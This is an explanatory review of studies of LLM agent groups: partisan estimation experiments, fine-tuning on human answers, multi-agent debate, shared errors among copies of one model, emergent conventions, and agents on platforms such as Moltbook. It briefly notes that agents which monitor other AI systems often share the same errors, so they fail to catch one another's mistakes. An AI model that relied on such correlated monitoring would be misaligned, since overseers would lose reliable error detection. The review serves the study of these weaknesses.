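People score 66.5 on this index, about half from bias and half from correction. The index is hard to interpret because agents with twice the human bias and no ability to correct themselves would get nearly the same score. It also has no upper limit, so a group can score higher than people do on a measure of human likeness.

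### Results by model and prompt

| Agents | Step-by-step reasoning | Change in group error | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, detailed personas | No | −7.59 | 5.23 |
| GPT-3.5, detailed personas | Yes | −1.08 | 3.37 |
| GPT-3.5, simple personas | No | −3.11 | −24.91 |
| GPT-3.5, simple personas | Yes | −2.07 | −22.20 |
| Vicuna, detailed personas | No | −0.68 | 4.36 |
| Vicuna, detailed personas | Yes | 2.87 | 5.68 |
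| Vicuna, simple personas | No | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Vicuna, simple personas | Yes | 0.59 | 3.94 |
| People | – | −33.16 | 33.35 |

GPT-3.5 agents with detailed personas and no step-by-step reasoning came closest to the human results. Their groups corrected themselves by 7.59 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.10 to 11.08), less than a quarter of the human correction, and their partisan bias was less than a sixth of the human bias. When the same agents reasoned step by step, the correction shrank to 1.08 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Vicuna's groups got worse with step-by-step reasoning and barely changed without it.

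The researchers also concluded that step-by-step reasoning makes partisan bias more human-like, by 13.64 points on average. Their table does not support this, since the difference averages about 1.6 points over the four pairs of conditions, and in GPT-3.5 with detailed personas, reasoning made the bias smaller.

### One question about soldiers

The average change of 7.59 combines results that vary a good deal by question. The published version of the study gives the change for each question. The figures here are for GPT-3.5 with detailed personas and no reasoning.

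| Question | True value | Change in error, people | Change in error, agents | Partisan bias, people | Partisan bias, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual donations to John Kerry, 2004 | $224.6 million | 0.5 | −7.7 | – | – |
| Californians who are Black, Hispanic or Asian | 60.2% | −2.9 | 1.1 | – | – |
| Unemployment rate, December 2016 | 4.9% | −40.7 | −2.3 | 23.4 | 3.9 |
| Tax revenue as a share of the economy, 2010 | 14.6% | −5.6 | 6.8 | 12.0 | −7.1 |
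| Military share of each federal dollar | 15 cents | −6.1 | 11.5 | 37.7 | 25.8 |
| Change in unauthorised immigrants from Mexico, 2007–2016 | −27.8% | −18.9 | 0.7 | 79.8 | 3.2 |
| Change in unemployment under Obama | −46% | −8.5 | 0.4 | 13.9 | 0.2 |
| US soldiers killed in Iraq, 2003–2011 | 4,486 | −183.2 | −71.2 | – | – |

The agents' whole improvement came from the question about soldiers. Their error on it fell by 71.2 percent of the true value, or about 3,200 deaths. On the other seven questions, their error rose by an average of 1.5 points. People also improved most on the soldiers question, but their error on the other questions still fell by an average of 11.7 points.

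The soldiers question is also one of the three on which Democrats and Republicans in the human experiment did not reliably differ. On the five where they did, which matter most for like-minded groups, people's errors fell by an average of 16 points, while the agents' errors rose slightly, by an average of 3.4 points.

Nearly all of the agents' partisan bias comes from the military question, since the biases on the other four questions cancel out. Their answers to the military question also worsened the most, by about 1.7 cents in the dollar. The study's two main findings, that the agents lean like partisans and correct themselves like a crowd, therefore rest on two different questions.

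Vicuna's average seems to hide the opposite pattern. Chuang and colleagues report that its groups improved on every question except immigration. If so, they must have got so much worse on immigration that it cancelled nearly all of the gains on the other seven questions.

The military question may also explain why simple personas reversed the bias. Before the fine-tuning described below, GPT-3.5 agents playing Republicans put military spending about 12 cents in the dollar higher than agents playing Democrats. Among people, Democrats' estimates were about 6 cents higher than Republicans'. Democrats who think the military gets too much money tend to overestimate what it gets. The model may have given Republicans high estimates because they favor military spending, which would confuse what partisans want with what they believe.

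### Agents who answered alone

*Evaluating LLM Agent Group Dynamics against Human Group Dynamics* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the study, also included control groups of agents who answered three times without seeing anyone else's estimate. The later version omits these groups, although they change how the results can be interpreted. The table shows the change in group error for GPT-3.5 in the first version, where the figures differ slightly from the later ones.

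| Persona and prompt | With peers' averages | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, no reasoning | −7.86 | −2.00 |
| Detailed, with reasoning | −0.11 | −10.65 |
| Simple, no reasoning | −3.07 | 4.56 |
| Simple, with reasoning | 0.83 | −12.96 |

Without reasoning, agents did better in groups than alone, as people do. When agents had detailed personas, about a quarter of the improvement would have happened without the group. With reasoning, agents improved a lot on their own and hardly at all in groups.

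Reasoning may move the model's estimates towards what it can recall about the true figure, while the party's average pulls them back towards the mistakes it was making in character. If so, the peers' averages made the reasoning agents less accurate. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because there were only four control runs per condition, against 12 with peers.

The first version also included instructions telling agents what to believe, which were meant to make them more partisan. An agent playing a typical Republican might be told that Obama had done a poor job of reducing unemployment. Groups with these instructions did slightly worse than agents with the same instructions who answered alone, by 2.4 points with reasoning and 1.5 without. The partisan bias shifted to the direction seen in people when the agents reasoned, but stayed strongly reversed when they did not.

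For the immigration question, the list of these instructions repeats the Republicans' sentence about military spending, apparently by mistake. If the agents received that sentence, they had no instruction about immigration, so this part of the study is weak evidence on whether induced bias blocks correction.

### Training on human answers

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, meaning they trained it further, on people's answers from the original experiment. They made one model for Democrats and one for Republicans. They trained both on four of the questions (military spending, immigration, soldiers and the change in unemployment) and tested them on the other four.

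Before fine-tuning, the agent groups' errors rose by 7.27 points on the training questions and 2.31 on the test questions. After fine-tuning, their errors fell by 21.59 and 14.10 points. People's errors fell by 54.15 and 12.16 points, so the fine-tuned agents improved slightly more than people on the test questions.

After fine-tuning, however, 29.94 percent of the agents' answers to the test questions were implausible, compared with none before it and 8.64 percent of people's answers. Implausible answers included those such as an unemployment rate below zero or above 49 percent. Up to 84.5 percent of the agents' estimates of the unemployment rate were negative, probably because the training set contained a similar question about the *change* in unemployment under Obama, to which nearly half of people gave a negative number.

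The researchers removed implausible answers before calculating their measures, as they did for people. With three in ten answers removed, the fine-tuned agents scored 31.97 for human likeness on the test questions, and people scored 29.83. The score mostly shows how little the index captures, because the agents gave unemployment rates below zero, which makes them easy to tell apart from people. The remaining answers still moved towards the truth on questions the models had not been trained on, which is some evidence of learning.

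### Why some groups improved

Human groups correct themselves when the people who start out more accurate revise less, which gives a positive revision coefficient. Chuang and colleagues calculated this coefficient for each question and found that groups of GPT-3.5 agents improved only where it was significantly positive. On the military question, where the groups got worse, it was 0.04, not significantly different from zero. The researchers conclude that the agents improve by the same mechanism as people.

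That claim goes further than the evidence. Averaging can move a group that mostly errs in one direction towards the truth only if its less accurate members revise their estimates more. An improvement should therefore almost always come with a positive coefficient in any system that averages, whether or not it resembles a person. The result does rule out an improvement produced by noise, or by every agent drifting towards the truth regardless of its peers.

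It also leaves open why the accurate agents held on to their answers. Accurate people may sense that their answers are reliable, but all 35 agents in a group are the same model, so none can be better informed than the others in the ordinary sense. One agent may give the right number of soldiers because of its biography or randomness in the output. If that number appears often in the model's training text, the agent may well give it again in the next round, whatever its neighbours answer. The coefficient would then measure how strongly the model has memorised the number.

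### Playing a partisan

A Republican who overestimates unemployment under Obama may believe the figure, may be guessing, or may be showing support for the party. An LLM agent told to be a Republican produces a number that a Republican might plausibly give. When it lowers the number after seeing its neighbours' average, it may be learning from them, but it may also be slipping out of character or predicting what people do in experiments of this kind. Estimates alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. Promising the agent money doesn't help either, because the promise is only more text in its prompt.

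Newer models differ widely in how they play partisans. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave five models the profiles of 526 voters who took part in a 2019 deliberative poll, and had them answer questions before and after reading the same balanced briefing. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real voters became 0.21 points less hostile to the other party, while GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. Hostility fell five to seven times as much among the personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 as it did among the real voters, and it hardly changed among DeepSeek V3's.

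Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on topics like pasta, gardening and chess. The personas of GPT-5.1 and Gemini both became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party, more than three times the human shift. The articles contained no evidence about the other party, so the personas can't have changed by weighing evidence about it. Wali and Tayyab argue that the models follow their own stereotype of the persona, a behavior they call self-sycophancy.

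All five models failed this direct test of whether persona agents change their minds as the people they represent do. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since the real voters also took part in moderated discussions and the models only read. It also concerns attitudes, which are easier to caricature than numbers.

Some models also drop an assigned position much more easily than others. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), agents with firmly opposed personas discussed a topic. Agents running on gpt-4.1 stayed in two camps, and the supporters' average became more extreme, moving from +0.67 to +0.91. Agents running on gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5 gave up their positions under pressure from their peers. Whether a group of agents playing Republicans keeps or gives up its error may therefore depend on which model the researcher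 uses.

### Models that can recall the answers

The eight questions have answers that anyone can look up, and the models' training text probably contains most of them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes 2025 work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who asked a language model for past values of economic and financial variables. The model often reproduced them almost exactly, even when told to ignore what happened after a given date. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) reports that the model gpt-6-luna inferred the level of an American consumer confidence index to within 2.2 points on average from data with the dates removed. It should be much easier for a model to give the unemployment rate in December 2016.

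If a model already knows the answers, an agent built on it can be wrong only because it is playing a role, so a group of such agents has no ignorance to correct. GPT-3.5 did not simply reproduce the answers, since its groups' average errors were roughly 50 to 70 percent of the true value. Much of that error, though, may have come from the question about soldiers and from the persona itself.

A model may be able to recall an answer without using it. The consumer confidence study checked whether its simulated forecasts repeated the errors in the model's recall, and found no sign that they did. Researchers could run the same check on the partisan crowds experiment by asking the model each question without a persona, then seeing whether the agents' estimates drift towards that answer or towards their neighbours' average. Where the model's recall is wrong, its answer and the neighbours' average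 differ from each other and from the truth.

The model's training text may also have included accounts of the experiment itself. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* came out in 2019, so its result could have been in GPT-3.5's training text, and newer models may have been trained on the study with agents as well. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested for this kind of contamination in 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using several classic experiments in economics and psychology.

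In one of them, the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and a refusal normally leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that refusing earned a fixed 40 points, which makes it sensible to turn down any lower offer. Only one of the 12 models set its threshold where the new rule required, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Across the other games, the models often matched people's opening moves but not how people ended up playing. Reversing the order of two possible actions lowered cooperation in one model by 58 percentage points.

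These were small models running on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models, though the method does. Derreumaux's invented crime figures, which no model could have memorised, would make a better test of like-minded agents than the number of soldiers killed in Iraq. Each agent could get its own noisy report of the invented figure, so some would be better informed than others.

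### Newer models

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a repetition of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of what a current model would do in the same networks.

The closest recent studies leave out either political parties or peer averages. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) had models estimate how many plastic disks were in a jar from 14 photographs. Their answers became slightly more accurate when they saw one another's estimates, and improved more when they discussed them. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), agents with different personalities talked in networks but barely changed their private numerical estimates, so social influence could do little to correct or amplify their errors.

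A repetition of the 2023 study would need the control groups that its published version dropped. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of agents agreed more than the human groups they were copying. Hiding the other agents' answers destroyed the agreement among agents that chatted without reasoning first, but barely reduced it among those that reasoned. Reasoning agents can reach the same answer because they are the same model, so a control group of agents that answer alone is needed to measure how much of their agreement or accuracy is due to the group.

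## Conformity and shared error in other groups of AI agents

Developers build most groups of LLM agents to do tasks, such as debating a maths problem, reviewing a paper or monitoring another AI system, rather than to imitate an experiment on people. They hope that one agent will catch another's mistakes. These agents usually have no political party, but they are often copies of one model. This makes them a homogeneous network in another sense, because they tend to make the same mistakes even before they communicate.

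### Copies of one model

If the true answer to a question is 10 and a model's answers centre on 14, averaging the answers of more copies of the model does not remove the error, just as polling more Republicans does not correct an overestimate that most of them share.

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, show how little copies of a model can differ. They linked 48 agents in two kinds of network and asked them whether medical statements, such as that the drug terbutaline treats asthma, were correct. Over ten rounds, each agent saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure. When all 48 agents ran on the same version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and had the same role, they started in complete agreement.

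Assigning random roles such as physician or mathematician made the agents change their answers more often, but they mostly switched back and forth, and 65 percent of runs still began in full agreement. Mixing in versions of the model further trained in medicine, chemistry and other fields had a much larger effect. On average, only about 70 percent of agents then gave the most common answer at the start, and that share rose by 17 to 19 percentage points over the ten rounds. This suggests that giving agents different roles is a poor substitute for using different models. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the groups converged on the truth.

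Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a four-option question, two models making random mistakes would match a third of the time. Two related Llama models matched 97 percent of the time. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, matched 99.9 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

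*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong. Each question had ten options, so if the models had been guessing, about 8 of the 37 would have picked the most popular wrong answer. On one question all 37 gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. The answer key may be wrong on some of these seven questions, but on the rest a vote among the models would have chosen the wrong answer.

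*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* also tested whether discussion helps copies of the same model, using groups that estimated the number of disks in a jar. When groups of three had one small model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the agreed estimate was more accurate than the average of the members' first answers, and the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Groups of three copies gained nothing from discussion, whichever model they used. The same happened when groups rated papers submitted to an AI conference.

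Mixed groups do worse than their best model alone when that model is much better than the others. Google's model alone beat the mixed groups at counting disks, and Anthropic's beat them at rating papers. But being the best at one task did not mean a model would do well at the other, since Google's came last at rating papers.

### Debates and abandoned right answers

In a multi-agent debate, each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and arguments, and answers again. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate with a vote among agents that did not communicate, using the same amount of computing power for both. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point in two of three models. The gain in the third was smaller and could be due to chance.

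In all three models, however, debate made groups more likely to be unanimously wrong. Someone who checks only the answers agents disagree on would therefore miss more mistakes after a debate. Lorenz and colleagues warned of the same danger when their students' estimates converged.

The researchers also interrupted agents just after they had read their peers' messages. The agents often already gave the changed answer, before doing any reasoning of their own. Neutral filler text did not have this effect. Much of the influence therefore seems to come from reading the messages rather than weighing their arguments.

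*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested copies of one model that debated each other against agents that reconsidered their answers alone. In one comparison, the debaters got 62.0 percent of questions right and the agents working alone got 65.3 percent. On a set of hard maths problems, copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reached 83.5 percent agreement after debating, against 73.0 percent when working alone.

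Agents running on another small model, Ministral-3-8B, abandoned a correct answer 70 percent of the time after seeing their peers' work on the maths problems. Simple conformity does not seem to explain this, because agreement among the agents fell from 55.2 to 42.3 percent, when giving in to their peers should have raised it. One possible explanation given in the study is that the longer prompt threw them off, regardless of what their peers had written.

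Mixing strong and weak models does not reliably prevent conformity or shared error. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that accuracy could fall as a debate went on, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often changed correct answers to incorrect ones after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments instead of challenging them.

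*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In its tests with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agents that were wrong and had at least one correct peer switched to a right answer between 8 and 9 percentage points more often than agents that were right switched to a wrong one.

The larger obstacle was that agents often had no correct peer to learn from. This was true in 49 percent of the 1,811 cases in which an agent was wrong and had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. If an agent had four peers, each with an independent, even chance of being right, all four would be wrong only 6 percent of the time. Hard questions would raise that 6 percent in any group, so errors shared between copies may explain only part of the difference.

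The researchers then varied how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. Accuracy was 5.6 percent with no correct peer, 14.0 percent with one, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three. A single correct peer helped little because the agents mostly followed the majority.

The size of the crowd can matter as well as the share that agrees. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents deciding whether to share political posts, using Mistral 7B, a small open model. An agent shared a post at most 1 percent of the time when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it, but between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. If estimates work in the same way, an agent may give more weight to the average of 100 peers than to the same average from ten. But Baumann and Starnini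 told their agents to maximise engagement, so the sharing does not show that the agents believed the posts.

Most of these debate and sharing experiments used small open models or GPT-4o, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. They show that groups of agents can conform in harmful ways, but they don't measure how often agents built on the newest models do so.

### A bias that no single agent shows

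A group of agents can develop a bias even if its members show none when tested alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

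In three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter within about 15 rounds. Some letters became the shared choice much more often than others. Two of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, had shown no significant preference in their first choices, before they had any games to remember.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in a simpler game with two letters, M and Q. After a match, agents repeated their letter 99.4 percent of the time, and after a mismatch they switched 97.3 percent of the time. Neither rule favours a letter. The bias appeared in the third game. After one history of two mismatches, agents chose M 85 percent of the time. After the mirror-image history, with M and Q swapped, they chose Q only 45 percent of the time and M the other 55 percent.

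If the two histories are equally common, agents pick M in about 70 percent of the third choices that follow them. They then meet M more often, match on it more often and repeat it. This effect would not show up in a test of the model's first choice.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the work to eleven pairs of words and four models: Llama 3.1, which the earlier study had also used, and three new ones. To simulate large groups with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. Interaction sometimes strengthened, created or reversed an individual preference. For example, Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

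The winning word became more predictable as groups grew. Beyond a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and word pair, and about 10,000 for another.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on several kinds of network. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the agents favoured the same word on every network.

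The network mattered more when the researchers tried to overturn an established word by adding agents that always used the other one. On the network where ties were spread most unevenly, these agents typically had to make up 3 percent of the total if they held the best-connected positions, 16 percent if they were placed at random and 35 percent if they held the least-connected positions.

A naming game has no right answer and rewards agreement, so none of these groups made an error. But the games show that a group's answer can shift in a consistent direction because every copy reacts to the same history in the same lopsided way. If agents reacted more strongly to high estimates than to low ones, a group answering a factual question could likewise drift upward, even if its first answers were centred on the truth.

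### Attention to a few sources

An agent that can read everyone may still take in only a few messages. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, model this by separating what an agent could see from what influences it. Each source gets a score, which is the reader's exposure to that source multiplied by the source's standing in the network. The reader's attention is then divided as follows:

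share of attention = score^(1/*β*) / sum of all sources' score^(1/*β*)

The number *β* is the attention width. Suppose a reader's three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With *β* = 1, they get 50, 30 and 20 percent of the reader's attention. With *β* = 3, they get about 39, 33 and 29 percent. With *β* = 0.1, the first source gets 99 percent.

Liu and colleagues measure the damage with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted independent answers that would give an equally reliable result. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each agent's share in the group's final answer. For 24 agents who count equally, it is 24, but it falls to 3.8 if one agent supplies half of the answer and the other 23 split the rest equally.

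They prove that when attention is narrow enough and the same source dominates for nearly everyone, the effective sample size cannot exceed 8, no matter how large the group is. Wide attention makes full use of the group only if ties are mutual and everyone has the same number of them. In a star network of 25 agents, their formula gives an effective sample size of only 3.8 even when attention is as wide as possible.

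Liu and colleagues tested the model on two tasks with copies of Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem, and the researchers put a confident agent with the wrong answer at the centre of the network. Accuracy was 64 percentage points higher with wide attention than with narrow attention. In the second, a game in which 16 agents try to identify a hidden liar, the difference was 61 points. Accuracy no longer collapsed under narrow attention when the researchers removed the dominant wrong source. Narrow attention is therefore dangerous mainly when the agent receiving it is wrong, as with the central people in the star networks of Becker, Brackbill and Centola.

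They also tried a remedy that lowers each source's weight through a penalty, which rises when the source gets more than its share of attention. With this remedy, accuracy on the clue problems rose from 10 to 61 percent during the discussion, but in the liar game it rose only from 5 to 18 percent.

The researchers set the attention width themselves, so these experiments don't show that language models naturally have narrow attention. Each agent saw only the messages of the sources that made up 90 percent of its attention. In the example with *β* = 0.1, an agent would see a single message. The results show what happens to a group whose members read only a few prominent peers. A ranking algorithm or a short context window could also limit their reading in this way.

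The proofs, like Golub and Jackson's, also assume that first answers are independent and centered on the truth. Answers from copies of one model can be neither. If the errors of every pair among 24 agents had a correlation of 0.5, equal attention would make the group only as reliable as 1.9 independent agents.

### Agents that stand in for the public

Other researchers give agents opinions and personas and treat the group as a model of society. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, say their findings concern language models, not people. They had 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration, and whether politics should move left or right. Twelve started on each side and one was neutral. The agents ran on one of three small open models, and from the second round they read what their neighbours had written. A different model rated each text from −1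 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

For each group, the researchers also ran the same agents alone for ten rounds, seeing only their own earlier replies. The table shows the averages. In the small-world network, agents have about six neighbours, most of them close by on a ring. The two-community network has dense ties within each half and few between them, but the agents are not divided between the halves by opinion.

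| | Alone | Everyone connected | Small-world network | Two communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of opinions, round 1 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| Variance of opinions, round 10 | 0.324 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.097 |
| Average distance from neutral, round 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average distance from neutral, round 10 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Runs in which one side vanished | – | 21 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 20 of 36 |

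The agents' opinions lost much of their variety even in solo runs, where no other agent influenced them, and nearly all of the loss came in the second round. This may be because only the first prompt told them how strongly to word their opinions. Without the solo runs, it would have been easy to attribute the whole loss to conformity.

Groups still became more extreme, whereas isolated agents became milder. In 21 of the 108 group runs, every agent ended at the same extreme. Averaging with equal social weights would have left an evenly split group near neutral. Three changes to the prompts, such as asking agents to reason from their own role, preserved some variety but mostly delayed the collapse by about a round.

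In 2024, Chuang and colleagues published a companion to their partisan crowds study, a simulation in which networks of agents discussed questions with a scientific answer. According to *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), these agents also drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias. Fadel and colleagues report that the consensus matched the scientific facts. This is a kind of correction, but it may have come from the model's own knowledge, since an agent playing a sceptic can give up the role.

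In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), thousands of agents, most of them running on ChatGPT, chose whom to talk to and tried to persuade one another about gun control, abortion and party politics. Most agents split into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp rather than converging on one view. The neutral share fell from 40 percent to 22.5 percent on party politics, 5.1 percent on abortion and 0.4 percent on gun control. By the end, between 48.5 and 88.3 percent of conversations were between agents with similar opinions, and agents became more extreme when their like-minded contacts were more extreme than they were.

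Because the left-leaning camp was larger, Piao and colleagues also tested agents that each talked only to one partner with the same opinion. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left after a single exchange, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right. Talking to a like-minded partner did not entrench the right-leaning agents' views, apparently because the model's own lean to the left had a stronger effect. When the researchers had agents check that their messages and opinions were consistent with their current position, the two camps became balanced.

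Piao's simulation produced two camps and Fadel's often produced one, possibly because Piao's agents could choose their partners and Fadel's could not. The beliefs agents are exposed to also matter. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) repeated an earlier simulation in which agents saw neighbours with similar beliefs, and the agents again became more polarised and more like their neighbours.

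*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes systematically varying such design choices, including how much agents remember and how many posts they see. Until researchers do this routinely, these simulations are weak evidence about echo chambers among people. They are better evidence about the agents, whose stated opinions depend on their neighbours, their instructions and the underlying model's lean.

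### Agents on social platforms

Some agents already talk to one another outside experiments. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the habits of the communities they posted in, and drifted from their stated personas.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same platform, describing the agents' behaviour there as "interaction without influence". Agents ignored feedback, and the content of their posts seemed to depend on their model or first prompt. The two studies measured different things, so agents may pick up a community's format and tone without changing the substance of their posts.

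Attention on Moltbook is concentrated, as in the model of Liu and colleagues. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10 percent of agents received nearly half of all interactions. However, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found no lasting influencers, so the top agents may not stay prominent long enough to steer the rest.

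In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied about 32,000 agents on another platform, Chirper.ai, over a year and found both homophily and social influence. That is closer to an echo chamber than anything reported from Moltbook. However, these platform studies measured links, wording, tone and ideology, but did not test whether agents that mostly meet similar agents become more or less accurate about facts.
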